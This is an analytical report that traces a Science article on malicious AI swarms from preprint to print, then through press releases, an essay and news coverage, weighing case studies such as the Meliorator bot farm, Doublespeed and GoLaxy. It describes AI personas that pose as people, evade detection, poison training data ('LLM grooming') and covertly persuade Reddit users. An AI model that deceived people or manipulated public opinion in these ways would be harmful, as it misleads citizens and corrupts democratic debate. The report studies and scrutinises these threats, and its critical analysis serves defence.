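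A few changes instead made the claims stronger. The printed text describes swarms as a threat to "democracy" rather than to "democratic discourse", as in the early text. The authors also changed "could transform" to "can transform" in their claim about swarms turning occasional disinformation into persistent manipulation.

They also cut a forecast from the 2025 text, which expected human operators to keep steering swarms in the near term, with the agents adapting only to a limited extent, before a later shift towards self-optimising swarms. The printed article instead makes minimal human oversight part of its definition of a swarm. The early text gave readers a better idea of which parts of the threat to expect first.

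Another sentence they removed said that field experiments "still find modest, if any, attitude shifts". The early text cited three studies as evidence that online campaigns have weak effects: Gregory Eady and others on Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, Christopher Bail and others on the same Russian agency's effect on American users in 2017, and Andrew Guess and others on social media feeds during an election. Only Eady's study is in the printed reference list. The authors add that the Russian agency also wanted to spread distrust, so a lack of change in votes doesn't prove that it failed. That is a fair point, but readers of *Science* see less of the evidence against large effects than readers of the preprint did.

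Lack of space may explain that cut. The reference list shrank from 58 works to 15, 13 of them from the early list. The authors also dropped a 2024 experiment on how persuasive AI-written propaganda is, which might have supported their case. The shorter list made the group's own work more prominent, with at least 7 of the 15 printed references (47%), compared with at least 21 of the 58 early ones (36%).

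The early text described "LLM grooming", the planting of false text for language models to learn from, as something that swarms could do. The printed version is firmer, adding the example of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network and the sentence "This threat is not theoretical". But the only work cited in that passage is a 2024 paper on poisoning training data, which the early version also listed, without mentioning Pravda. The main text gives no reference for the analysis of the network.

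### Politicians, governments and AI companies

The early text named politicians among the people swarms might harass. Its history of propaganda began with Soviet and American operations during the Cold War, and its main modern example was Russian. The authors mentioned campaigns in Brazil and the Philippines but didn't single out domestic politicians as a main source of the problem.

In *Science*, Schroeder and the other authors write that "domestic political elites and parties" increasingly drive online manipulation, alongside foreign states. They want safeguards to cover parties, campaigns and officeholders.

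The same concern affects what they say about defensive AI. In the early text, they wrote that a proactive defence "must harness AI technology itself", with agents spreading accurate information and "pro-democratic counter-narratives". They already wanted clear labels and human oversight. The danger they described was that too many defensive posts could drown out real people.

The printed article keeps that warning and adds the one about government misuse, as well as a demand for public criteria that define a manipulative campaign. The authors also explain that well-meaning swarms would be at a disadvantage because outrage and fear often spread better than civil messages, and because honest operators cannot use deception.

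The authors ask less of AI developers in the printed version than in the early abstract. One of the abstract's three groups of measures covered the models themselves: standard tests of how persuasive they are, tools for proving where content comes from, and watermarks, which are hidden or visible marks that identify AI output. In print, the persuasion tests appear only in part of one sentence near the end, and the authors ask for watermarks only on the output of defensive agents. They give far more space to platforms and to the market for fake engagement. That focus may be more practical, since a swarm operator can choose an openly available model whose makers no longer control it, but the authors don't give this reason.

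### From a UN-backed Observatory to a network

The first version of the text described the Observatory in some detail. It would have UN backing and a governing board, and the authors linked it to the UN's advisory body on AI. Platforms and AI companies would send it anonymised signs of coordination, and civil-society groups would add their own reports. The Observatory would issue quick advisories, ranking each incident by certainty about its source and expected civic harm. It would also keep a public, searchable database of confirmed operations.

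The first step away from this plan may have been deleting the word "UN-backed". The authors also kept a copy of the preprint on the Open Science Framework (OSF), another site for sharing research. In the abstract of its fourth version there, Schroeder and the others propose "a AI Influence Observatory". The article "a" is correct before "UN-backed" but not before "AI", so somebody probably deleted "UN-backed" without correcting the article. The rest of that abstract still has the three groups of measures from the early text.

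By January 2026 the authors had renamed and redesigned the body. In the printed article they propose a "distributed" network, with multilateral institutions as only one kind of member. It would give approved researchers secure access to data. The authors also say the network should not "impose top-down reputational penalties", which seems like a step back from ranking incidents by harm.

The authors also want an "impartial multilateral investigatory mechanism" for serious cross-border cases. They no longer say who would run it, but the UN could still have a part, since it is a multilateral institution.

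One phrase from the original plan seems to have survived in the last paragraph of the *Science* article, which expresses the hope that "governments launch an AI Influence Observatory" in almost the same words as the early text, although the article's main proposal is for a network of mostly non-governmental groups. Marcus and colleagues were much clearer in their essay, writing that the Observatory "cannot be a government-run 'Ministry of Truth'". They described a network of academic groups and non-governmental organisations and did not mention multilateral institutions.

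The later design is harder for one government to capture and could start without an agreement among states. But it leaves more practical questions open than a UN-backed body, which would at least have had an obvious place to ask for money and a board to settle disputes. The printed article does not name a founding member or a budget for the network, or specify who would decide when two groups disagree about whether a campaign is a swarm.

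### What the changes reveal about peer review

Several additions to the printed article read like answers to an outside reviewer. The authors now explain why good swarms couldn't simply fight bad ones. After describing how markets fail to punish platforms, they add that governments can fail too. They also state that they "distinguish documented trends from projections", a promise a reviewer might request from forecasters.

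Comparing drafts alone doesn't show which changes came from a reviewer. An editor or any of the 22 authors could have asked for the same changes. With Marcus and Bostrom in the same group, someone may well have objected to a sentence about the future of AI without being prompted by *Science*.

The dates are consistent with Ressa having also influenced the new material on domestic politicians and journalism, but they don't establish that she did. In the published article, the authors want investigative journalism to contribute evidence to the Observatory, while the early text mentioned only reports from civil-society groups. This addition fits her career and, as her declared interests show, her business. But the authors had cited research on paid disinformation in the Philippines before she joined, so the subject wasn't new to them.

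*Science* printed the October subtitle under the title in January. Policy Forum articles usually carry a one-sentence summary there, so the authors may have been preparing the text for the journal by early October, possibly with an editor already involved. The printed article does not say when it was submitted or accepted.

### Attention to the preprint in 2025

The preprint attracted some notice before *Science* published it. A user called anigbrowl posted a link to the second OSF version on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the title *Malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. The post received two comments and 21 points, which come mainly from readers' votes. Its item number suggests a date around the middle of 2025.

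That is a small response for a site where popular posts collect hundreds of points, although one post is little evidence of how many researchers or officials read the preprint. The preprint already contained the main claims that newspapers would report in January, including the fake consensus, the mass harassment and the thousands of personas run by one operator. By then Ressa, a Nobel laureate, had also become an author, and *Science* had accepted the paper. Both changes came before the wider coverage, so the record doesn't show how much of it was due to Ressa's name and how much to the journal's.

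## Press releases and essays by the authors and their institutions

When *Science* published the article, several of the authors' institutions issued press releases, many containing the same sentences. Schroeder, Marcus and Kunst also wrote an essay for Marcus's newsletter, citing real cases that are not in the article's four printed pages.

### How a Science paper reaches reporters

*Science* prepares a weekly press package, SciPak, about its upcoming papers. Reporters can read it early on EurekAlert, AAAS's press release service, if they accept an embargo, which means they agree not to make the information public until a set date and time (EurekAlert!, 2018). Press officers at the authors' universities can write their own releases before the embargo ends.

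News about *Science* papers therefore tends to appear on Thursday afternoons, as Cutts (2026) points out in *What is research journal embargo?*. 22 January 2026 was a Thursday. Newsrooms with no contact can publish the same story within an hour of each other because they were all waiting for the same embargo to lift.

The preprint had been online for eight months, and a reporter who found it could have written about it at any time. The embargo set a date for coverage and gave many outlets a reason to cover the subject at once.

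AAAS titled its release *Malicious AI swarms pose emergent threats to democracy* (2026). SINTEF lists it among its publications online as an "interview", with Schroeder as the author. That probably doesn't mean Schroeder wrote it, because a Czech television report, *Roje AI mohou rozvrátit demokracie, varují výzkumníci*, has the same label and author. SINTEF seems to record media coverage of its researchers this way.

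### One text in several releases

The Max Planck Society, the University of Konstanz, City St George's and two institutes at Ruhr University Bochum all published versions of one text. Each begins with the idea that future influence operations may look less like "copy-paste bots" than like communities of AI personas that can "manufacture the appearance of public agreement at scale". The *Science* article does not contain that phrase, so the press offices cannot have taken it from there.

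| Institution | Date | Authors quoted | How hard swarms are to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Planck Society | Week of 22 January | Cha | "far more difficult to detect" |
| Ruhr University Bochum | Week of 22 January | Cha | "far more difficult to detect" |
| City St George's | 22 January | Baronchelli | "could be harder to detect" |
| University of Konstanz | 23 January | Garcia, Kunst | "could be harder to detect" |
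| UBC Computer Science | Undated | Leyton-Brown, Schroeder, Kunst | "will be harder to detect" |
| BI Norwegian Business School | 23 January | Kunst, Schroeder | "harder to track" |

One of the two Bochum computer security institutes posted the text as *AI “swarms” could fake public consensus and quietly distort democracy*, and the other posted the same wording, including a missing hyphen in "privacypreserving". Both directed questions to the press office of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, where Cha works, so the text almost certainly came from there.

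The Max Planck Society's version is firmer than the others. City St George's wrote that swarms could be harder to detect because their varied posts would still move "in coordinated patterns". Max Planck wrote that the posts move "in lockstep" and did not hedge the claim about detection. City St George's and Konstanz published almost the same cautious sentence, so it was probably in the original and someone at Max Planck strengthened it. The *Science* authors wrote only that mimicry helps swarms evade older detectors, and they gave no measurement of how much.

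Konstanz made other changes in *The next generation of disinformation* (2026), adding the article's claims about slow cultural change and the contamination of AI training data, and leaving out simulation. Its German release, *Die nächste Generation an Desinformation*, replaces the name "AI Influence Observatory" with a phrase meaning "distributed observation centres", so a German reader would not have learned that the authors were proposing a single, named network.

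UBC Computer Science rewrote most of the shared text but kept some of it, including a phrase about the "monetization of inauthentic engagement" that is not in the article. Its quotation from Schroeder, about a danger that "isn't only false content", is also very close to a sentence in the shared text.

The co-authors' quotations were the most original part, and they tended to connect the warning with each co-author's own research. Cha compared swarms with the misinformation that crossed borders during the pandemic. Baronchelli said the danger had shifted from persuading people to manipulating what they think is normal, and called for rules that cover groups of AI agents as well as single models. Garcia wanted researchers to study how AI agents behave collectively, using the methods of behavioural science. Leyton-Brown expected people to trust unknown voices less, which "could empower celebrities"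 and make it harder for grassroots messages to spread.

BI Norwegian Business School wrote a different release and used the most alarming language. It called swarms a "new existential threat", a phrase the authors do not use in *Science*. It also wrote that the AI "constantly runs millions" of small tests on its audience, where the authors wrote "may run".

BI emphasized simulation, which Schroeder uses to study influence campaigns, and described it as one of the most effective measures. In the article, the authors give simulation a single paragraph and describe stronger proof of who is behind an account as "among the most promising" ways to make manipulation expensive.

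### Whether there was a coordinated campaign

The shared text shows that a draft circulated among the press offices, most likely from the two lead authors. Kunst's remark about a single actor controlling thousands of profiles appears in both the BI and Konstanz releases, and UBC Computer Science quoted Schroeder and Kunst, although neither works there.

Konstanz's German release includes a link to the *Science* press package that Microsoft's Outlook email service had rewritten. Outlook can rewrite links in incoming messages so that it can check them for danger, and it puts the recipient's address into the new link, in this case Schroeder's work address. The link also contains a long number which, read in Microsoft's usual time format, gives the afternoon of 9 January 2026. So Schroeder probably received a note about the press package about two weeks before publication and passed it on. This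 doesn't establish who wrote the rest of the text.

This coordination was routine. Universities with authors on the same paper often share a draft release, and the embargo gives them a common date. None of the university releases mentions a press agency, a budget or a plan for a longer campaign, and the acknowledgements in *Science* name no funder or publicist. Somebody may have paid for publicity without leaving a public record, but there is no evidence of that, and the authors would not have needed it to get this much attention.

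The releases on the Max Planck, Bochum, Konstanz and City St George's websites shared one text, with a new quotation from a co-author, which affects how much weight to give them. Someone who found the warning on all four sites could easily think that the institutions had assessed it separately. Every release named the institution's own author, so readers could at least see who was speaking, whereas the operator of a swarm hides that connection.

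### The essay on Marcus's newsletter

Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst published their essay on or soon after 22 January. They wrote that the article had "just appeared" and linked to WIRED's coverage from that day. Marcus introduced the essay as a joint one, and it is signed by Schroeder, Marcus and Kunst, in that order. The article's other 19 authors did not sign it.

The essay has five proposals:

1. Platforms should look for coordination all the time, instead of deleting thousands of accounts after a campaign has done its damage. They should check whether the meaning of different accounts' posts shifts together, or whether a story spreads too efficiently for unconnected people.
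2. Researchers should release test swarms into simulated social networks and repair the safeguards that fail.
3. Policymakers should encourage anonymous proof that an account belongs to a unique person. The authors would require it for "high-reach interactions", so ordinary posts to a few friends might not need it.
4. Laws should guarantee approved researchers free access to platform data, with protection for users' privacy.
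5. Academic groups and non-governmental organisations should run the AI Influence Observatory, which would identify swarms without judging whether their opinions are right.

In the essay, the authors want a legal "right to study". This is a stronger demand for data than in *Science*, where they want policymakers to "encourage" access and offer incentives "where appropriate".

Marcus and colleagues also write that society must "change the economics of manipulation", and they concentrate on making fake accounts expensive to create. They leave out the article's most direct economic measures, which are that swarm content should earn nothing and that advertisers and app stores should drop platforms that refuse to act.

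Their stated goal is also more ambitious. In *Science*, the authors accept that defences will not be foolproof and aim to raise the attacker's costs. In the essay, the three want a whole network to collapse "the moment one bot is detected" and want it to be "technically impossible" to build a convincing fake crowd. They concede that their five proposals do not guarantee safety, and the proposals would not make such a crowd impossible, since an operator could still, for example, pay real people for their credentials.

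Marcus and colleagues use four examples to argue that the danger has begun to appear. The printed article mentions none of them. All four were public before January, so lack of space is a more likely reason for the omission than timing.

### The Russian bot farm

The essay's strongest example of a real operation is a group of 968 accounts on X. The U.S. Department of Justice announced a search of these accounts and the seizure of two internet domains in *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024). Staff at the Russian state broadcaster RT led development of the software behind the accounts, and an officer of Russia's FSB security service led the organisation that used it.

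Marcus and colleagues describe the accounts as impersonating Americans, though the department wrote only that they "often" did. One account posed as an invented Minneapolis resident and posted a video in which Vladimir Putin claimed that parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania had been gifts from Russian forces.

The FBI and partner agencies described the software, Meliorator, in *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024). Its control panel had a tab for "souls", the invented people, and a tab for "thoughts", the actions they could carry out. An operator chose some of a persona's characteristics, and the software filled in the rest of the biography and registered an account. The software could then like, share and comment according to prepared scenarios.

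There were three types of persona. Some had full profiles and AI-generated photographs, and did most of the posting. Others had almost empty profiles and mainly liked existing posts. The most convincing used collected data to look like real people, gained followers and repeated disinformation from elsewhere.

This was more advanced than a copy-paste botnet, but it was not a swarm as the *Science* authors define one. It worked only on X, although the code contained references to Facebook and Instagram. The software could answer direct messages but generally did not, because that would have required real-time responses. The FBI describes stored identities and automated actions, but no agents that learned from people's reactions and adapted.

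The accounts could also be identified by their user agent string, the short description of itself that a browser sends to websites, because the software gave every persona the same one. X had found and suspended many of the accounts before the government acted. Neither the U.S. Department of Justice nor the FBI estimated how many people the posts had persuaded.

### One in five accounts

Marcus and colleagues also cite an estimate that about one in five "accounts/posts" in conversations about major events was automated. The estimate comes from *What is a Social Media Bot?* (2025) by Ng and Carley, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. They analysed about 5 billion tweets by 200 million users in seven Twitter datasets. The subjects included the 2019 Canadian election, the 2020 US election and the pandemic, but also the superhero films *Black Panther* and *Captain Marvel*.

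A program called BotHunter labelled each user as a bot or a human. It labelled about 20% of users as bots on average, and 43% in the data on the US election. The share of posts that came from bots could be quite different, since some accounts post much more than others.

The figure also depends on the program's mistakes. Suppose that only 10% of accounts were bots, and that the program caught 80% of them but wrongly labelled 13% of the humans as bots. The estimate would be (0.10 × 0.80) + (0.90 × 0.13) = 0.197, or about twice the true share. These error rates are invented, but they show why such an estimate needs care when most accounts are human.

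Even if the 20% figure is exactly right, it is not an estimate of swarms, because Ng and Carley count any automated account, whatever its purpose. Their data included one that posted public health information about the coronavirus. Most of the conversations took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The bots tended to use features that are easy to automate, such as extra hashtags, while humans were more likely to reply within a discussion. To succeed, a swarm would have to behave more like the humans.

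### Doublespeed

Doublespeed is a start-up that sells access to AI-run social media accounts. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz put $1 million into it, according to Ynet's *Public opinion for sale*. Marcus and colleagues quote its promises to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts" and to imitate natural behaviour on physical phones. Both promises come from the company's website, according to 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media*.

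A hack provided better evidence than Doublespeed's advertising. The hacker gained control of more than 1,000 of the company's smartphones, and 404 Media reported in *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* that Doublespeed used them to manage at least hundreds of AI-generated accounts. The accounts promoted products, often without disclosing, as required, that the posts were advertisements.

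Doublespeed's business was real, but the hack exposed covert advertising. An October 2025 blog summary of 404 Media's first report gives a price of $1,500 to $7,500 a month and says Doublespeed denied supporting political efforts. A human did the last 5% of the work on the content. Nothing in these reports shows the accounts learning from replies or agreeing on tactics with each other.

The Doublespeed example best supports the *Science* authors' case for disrupting the market for manipulation, because it shows that a customer can rent many convincing accounts without building any software. A political client could want the same service from a less selective company.

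### GoLaxy

GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, comes closest to the authors' definition, but the evidence is mainly the company's own claims. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released nearly 400 pages of leaked company documents on 8 September 2025. Marcus and colleagues write that the documents describe an "AI-driven influence machine", a phrase from the title Goldstein and Benson gave the collection in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

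According to the documents, GoLaxy planned to collect data from social media, use it to build psychological profiles of particular people, and then have AI personas talk to them in ways that suited each profile. The files included dossiers on 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. In *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), The Online Citizen reported that the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab also found 170 profiles of Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records, which is roughly one record for every person in Taiwan.

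A database of targets does not prove that an operation reached them. In a report excerpted by the AI Incident Database, the *New York Times* wrote that GoLaxy "privately claims" it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government, but a company that sells influence has reason to exaggerate.

The Record reported that, according to the documents, the personas were already in use in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and possibly in the United States. Benson, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, was at first "very skeptical" of the files but later found the personas' adaptability the most striking part. GoLaxy denied the allegations to the *New York Times*. Goldstein said pages began to disappear from GoLaxy's website after the newspaper asked for comment.

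In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (May 2026), Benson and Goldstein still wrote only that GoLaxy "claims to have worked" for Chinese intelligence and military institutions. They were less cautious about the personas, writing that the company uses them to manipulate people. None of these accounts identifies a set of GoLaxy profiles whose behaviour outsiders could test against the definition.

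| Condition for a swarm | Russian bot farm | Doublespeed | GoLaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | Identities, but no evidence of memory | Lasting accounts, memory unknown | Detailed personas claimed, memory unclear |
| Common goal, varied messages | Yes | Advertised | Claimed |
| Adapts in real time | No evidence | No evidence | Claimed |
| Very little supervision | Partly automated | Mostly automated, with human editing | Unclear |
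| Can work across platforms | Only X | Unclear | Unclear |

These cases support the essay's phrase "signs of industrialization" better than its reference to "today's swarms, now emerging". A government and a start-up automated fake accounts, and another company claimed to do something more sophisticated, but none of these is a confirmed swarm.

### Interviews and later articles

Schroeder and Kunst were more careful about this in conversation. On CXOTalk, an interview programme for business executives, the host called AI swarms "the most dangerous influence weapons ever built". Schroeder described a range from complete human control to complete autonomy, with swarms at the point where a person only occasionally gives broad instructions. One agent might control a single persona's email, X, Bluesky and Facebook accounts, so a platform that looked only at its own data could miss the connection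 between them.

A viewer asked whether swarms were already coordinating on several platforms. Schroeder answered that researchers lacked the methods to detect this, but that he "would assume" attempts existed. Kunst thought the coordination was probably still imperfect. The programme's web page, however, described these networks as having become a "documented reality" and cited AI-generated content in the 2024 elections as evidence.

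In *The New Influence War*, an article about Goldenberg's part in the work, the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard similarly leapt from AI-generated propaganda in Taiwan and India to the conclusion that "this threat is already here". But one person with an image generator can make a deepfake, so finding one in an election does not show that a swarm was involved. The institute also advised companies to watch for swarms that might attack their brands or disturb financial markets. The article did not quote Goldenberg, so it is unclear whether that advice was Goldenberg's or the institute writer's.

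In June 2026 Schroeder again discussed the difficulty of gathering evidence in SINTEF's *Researcher warns against the influence of malicious AI swarms*. Schroeder's team had studied how the 5G conspiracy theory spread in 2020 by analysing Twitter activity before, during and after its peak. Schroeder said that the major platforms had since closed the channels researchers used to collect such data, so a similar study of swarms was no longer possible.

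## What WIRED and the Guardian reported

WIRED and the *Guardian* published stories about the swarm article on 22 January 2026, the day the embargo ended. Both reporters interviewed authors and asked outsiders for their opinions. The stories also contain claims that are not in the article, including a date by which the danger could arrive and a report of AI-run accounts already operating in Taiwan.

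### WIRED on the Russian troll farm

David Gilbert, who reports on disinformation for WIRED, opened his article with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm that tried to influence the 2016 US election. Hundreds of its employees posted on social media from desks in St Petersburg. Gilbert described a future in which one person with the latest AI tools commands thousands of accounts that write their own posts and adapt without constant supervision.

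This comparison shows more clearly what an operator would save than what the operator would gain. Schroeder and the other authors acknowledge that the agency's Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. A smaller payroll would not have changed that. To have more effect, a swarm would have to persuade people better than the Russian employees did, or reach people they missed.

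Kunst told WIRED that "technological advancements have made the classic bot approach outdated", a claim about what the technology allows. An outside expert told the *Guardian* the same day that many operators still used the classic approach.

Gilbert sought an outside reaction from Nina Jankowicz, who called the future the paper describes "Russian troll farms on steroids". WIRED described her as the Biden administration's former "disinformation czar". Her actual job was running the Disinformation Governance Board, a Department of Homeland Security body that the government suspended within weeks in 2022 after critics called it a threat to free speech.

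Jankowicz now heads the American Sunlight Project, a group that campaigns against disinformation. In 2025 it warned that the pro-Kremlin Pravda network might be "grooming" language models, an idea that also appears in the *Science* article. Jankowicz was not one of the 22 authors but already shared part of their argument. The remark is an expert's reaction to a scenario and adds no evidence that the scenario will happen.

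### Why nobody could count the swarms

In the WIRED story, Kunst said that swarms would be hard to detect because they imitate people, and that platforms had restricted the data researchers would need to look for them. The authors could not say whether any swarms existed or how common they were, but Kunst was fairly sure that somebody was testing them. Nine months later, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* still reported no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating on a large scale.

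A failed search tells researchers little if their tools are poor. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a swarm is active on a platform, and that the available tools would find a real one only 10% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to 47%:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

If tools could find 90% of swarms, a search that found none would lower the estimate from 50% to 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the authors care so much about access to data. The lack of good tools is no reason to raise the estimate above 50%, so Kunst's belief that somebody was testing swarms had to rest on other grounds, such as how easy they had become to build.

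### The Guardian on political leaders and 2028

Robert Booth, the *Guardian*'s UK technology editor, wrote *Experts warn of threat to democracy from ‘AI bot swarms’ infesting social media* (2026). He began with "political leaders" who could soon use swarms to reshape public opinion, whereas Gilbert began with a foreign troll farm. The *Science* article includes both dangers, but Booth's opening is closer to the article's late addition about politicians who manipulate their own citizens.

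The second sentence of Booth's story described a "global consortium" that included Ressa, identified as a Nobel peace prize winner, and researchers from Berkeley, Harvard, Oxford, Cambridge and Yale. The opening named no other author. Schroeder and Kunst, who led the work, appeared later, and neither works at any of the five universities. The opening gave the warning the prestige of better-known names, but anyone who read no further would have had a poor idea of who was behind it. Booth's choice is understandable, since far more readers have heard of Harvard than of SINTEF.

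Under its headline, the *Guardian* also cited AI researchers as saying the technology could be deployed at scale to disrupt the 2028 US presidential election. The *Science* article doesn't mention 2028, only "the next few years" and "upcoming elections", so the date probably came from interviews.

A date makes the warning easier to picture, but "could be deployed" is a weak prediction. If no swarm appears by November 2028, the researchers can say that it was only a possibility, or that a swarm went undetected. To make the prediction testable, they would have to give a probability and specify what evidence would count, such as a network that outside investigators had checked against the five-part definition.

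Schroeder told Booth that it was "just frightening how easy these things are to vibe code", referring to small armies of bots that can navigate social media and email. Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI system in ordinary language and letting it write the code.

This is useful testimony from someone who builds simulations of influence campaigns, and it suggests that a shortage of programmers will not hold operators back. But operators still have to register accounts, keep them from being banned, and attract an audience, and platforms can make each step harder even if the code costs almost nothing.

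### Puma Shen's account of Taiwan

Booth also interviewed Puma Shen, a member of Taiwan's parliament who has studied Chinese disinformation for years. Shen said AI accounts were already talking to Taiwanese users about politics. He said they rarely praised China and instead overwhelmed people with information that was hard to check, or encouraged them to stay neutral on the grounds that the dispute with China was so complicated.

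If Shen was right, this was subtler than most propaganda. Tiring voters until they stop paying attention is easier than getting them to admire Beijing, which requires overcoming what they already believe. Language models also suit this approach because they can produce long, plausible answers at almost no cost and keep arguing indefinitely.

The same subtlety makes the account hard to verify. Many real people think a conflict is complicated and outsiders should not take sides, and some of them write at length. Anyone who treats such comments as a sign of AI will sometimes accuse a sincere person, which is one of the harms the *Science* authors describe. Confirming Shen's suspicion would take evidence about the accounts, such as shared login details or replies timed too regularly for separate people.

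Shen also had a political stake in the subject. Shen belongs to Taiwan's governing Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing's campaigns often attack. Tang, one of the 22 authors, is the Taiwanese government's cyber ambassador. The *Guardian*'s most concrete example of AI accounts in use came from one interested witness. That doesn't make Shen wrong, and a frequent target may notice new tactics early.

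Later reports from Taiwan support parts of the account. In June 2026, *Chinese Network Launches Hundreds of Fake Dating Accounts* (Lin, 2026) described 294 coordinated accounts on Meta's Threads that posed as attractive women looking for Taiwanese husbands. The monitoring company NewsGuard judged that the accounts were ready to influence local elections in November. In September, *China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) reported that researchers had found part of an AI prompt in the editing history of a Chinese content farm's post. The prompt, which someone had deleted within two minutes, asked for an article of up to 500 words in Traditional Chinese for a Taiwanese audience.

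The leftover prompt is good evidence that somebody used AI to write for Taiwanese readers. But the prompt produced an article, whereas Shen had described conversations. The other cases are weaker evidence. Jao noted that a network Meta disrupted in March seemed to rely on manual coordination, and that a 2024 campaign with AI-generated news anchors got almost no response from real users.

### Trauthig's doubts and Wooldridge's view

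Booth asked two outside experts whether the warning was realistic. Inga Trauthig, who researches propaganda technology, doubted that campaigns would soon use such systems. Trauthig said political propagandists mostly still used older tools, and that the 2024 elections had seen less AI microtargeting than people had predicted. Microtargeting means using voter data to send different messages to small groups or individuals.

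Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford who did not co-write the article, found the threat plausible and technically feasible. He has worked for decades on systems in which many software agents interact, and wrote a standard textbook about them, so he was well placed to judge whether someone could build a swarm.

Both can be right, because Wooldridge was talking about what the technology can do and Trauthig about what campaigners choose to do with it. A campaign manager might know that a swarm is possible and still prefer ordinary advertising, because advertising is legal and familiar, and because a swarm, if exposed, could lose the candidate more votes than it won.

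Trauthig's example from 2024 is the best evidence in either story for expecting slow adoption. Dozens of countries held elections that year, and language models could already write a different message for every voter, but the predicted flood of such messages did not arrive. Experts who reasoned from what was technically possible overestimated what would happen, and the swarm warning depends partly on the same kind of reasoning.

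But 2024 was a better test of AI-written messages than of swarms. AI agents were much less able then to run accounts for long periods with little help, so campaigners had not yet rejected the tool that the *Science* authors fear. Researchers are also more likely to hear about the methods of ordinary campaigns than those of an intelligence service. And slow adoption by most campaigners would be little comfort if one well-funded state adopted swarms early.

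Neither expert settled whether a working swarm would change votes. Wooldridge's view makes it unwise to dismiss the threat as science fiction, but if Trauthig is right, it may not arrive in 2028.

### Live Science and the longer interviews

Six days after the first stories, Patrick Pester interviewed Kunst and Schroeder for Live Science's *Next-generation AI 'swarms' will invade social media by mimicking human behavior* (2026). Pester wrote that the researchers gave no timeline and that nobody knew how far operators had already deployed swarms. The *Guardian* had given the year 2028, so the two outlets left different impressions of how precise the warning was.

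In the interviews, Kunst also said that the number of agents in a swarm could grow with the available computing power, unless platforms limited it. But a small local group would notice a sudden rush of new members, so an operator might send in only a few. Schroeder agreed that numbers could matter less as the technology improved, saying "the more sophisticated these bots are, the less you actually need". If so, a platform that looks only for large clusters of accounts could miss swarms that target small communities.

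Live Science was less careful with its main example. Pester wrote that mass manipulation was "far from hypothetical" and cited an experiment in which researchers used chatbots to argue with members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview. Reddit threatened legal action over the experiment. According to the preliminary findings, the chatbots were three to six times as persuasive as human users.

The experiment is relevant because it took place on a real forum whose members did not know they were talking to machines. But Pester described it as an attempt to manipulate four million users, which is roughly the forum's whole membership, and far fewer must have read or answered the chatbots. People also go to r/changemyview to have their opinions challenged, so they may be easier to persuade than people elsewhere. The chatbots tried to win arguments one at a time, while a swarm would also pretend to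 be a crowd.

Pester also noted that bots make up more than half of all web traffic. That figure includes all automated visits, such as those by search engines and programs that copy pages, so it doesn't measure how many social media users are fake.

Schroeder appeared on the radio programme Radio Ecoshock on 11 February, in an interview titled *AI SWARMS* (2026). Schroeder and Kunst gave the longest English-language interview on 4 May, speaking for almost an hour on CXOTalk. In that interview, Schroeder said that experts at the platforms had noticed more automation in coordinated behaviour. This was second-hand, but one of the few hints in the coverage of what platform staff could see.

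Kunst said on CXOTalk that even when a swarm's individual posts look human, researchers might find it by measuring how similar the accounts' messages are in meaning, when replies appear, and whether the same accounts keep answering one another. The interviewer, Michael Krigsman, then described a TikTok post about Elon Musk's properties. It had more than 600 comments, most of them supporting Musk. Krigsman thought it "obvious" that these were fake, because there were so many and they agreed so consistently.

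The comments may have been fake, but Musk has millions of real admirers, and a post about him is likely to attract them. Schroeder answered that language models were almost indistinguishable from people on social networks, but did not question whether a language model had written these comments. He missed a chance to explain that agreement alone does not prove coordination, which is why the tests Kunst had just described also check timing and connections.

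### John Naughton's column

John Naughton took up the warning in the *Observer*, the *Guardian*'s Sunday sister paper until its sale in 2025. *‘AI swarms’ are mass-producing credible misinformation. Democracy may get stung* linked to the *Science* article and quoted it at length. The column has no interviews, but Naughton added an argument about how little anyone outside the technology companies knows.

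X does not publish a breakdown of real and automated accounts. Naughton found estimates of the automated share that ranged from about 5% of users to 64%, and concluded that the size of the range was part of the problem. He separated fully automated accounts from "cyborgs", which are run by a person who uses software for some of the posting, liking or replying. Studies that count cyborgs as bots will report a much higher share, which explains some of the disagreement.

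The conclusion is sound, but the passage links to an odd source for its figures, a shared answer from Grok, the chatbot built into X. Grok may have summarised real studies correctly, but a reader tracing the 64% figure has to start with its account of the research, supplied by the company that Naughton criticises for withholding data.

Naughton also connected swarms with the Eliza effect, people's tendency to attribute understanding and feelings to chatbots. The name comes from ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that users confided in. Naughton suggested that people who trust ChatGPT with their health or emotional problems may be more open to propaganda from a language model.

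The comparison with ELIZA fits a chatbot better than a swarm. ELIZA's users could know that they were talking to a program, yet they surprised observers by responding to it as they would to a person. A swarm depends on people never finding out. They would trust a persona because they took it for a neighbour, which is closer to ordinary deception. The column's other comparison, with the "manufacturing" of consent by mass media, fits better, since the *Science* article also deals with how an opinion comes to look like everyone's.

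### Why later stories relied on these two

The argument had been free to read online since May 2025, so access alone does not explain why many later writers used WIRED or the *Guardian*. The two stories were quicker to read than the article and had what a short news item needs, including named people, vivid quotations and a future election. Marcus and colleagues also sent readers to WIRED's coverage in the opening note to their essay. In June, SINTEF repeated Schroeder's remark about vibe coding and credited the *Guardian*.

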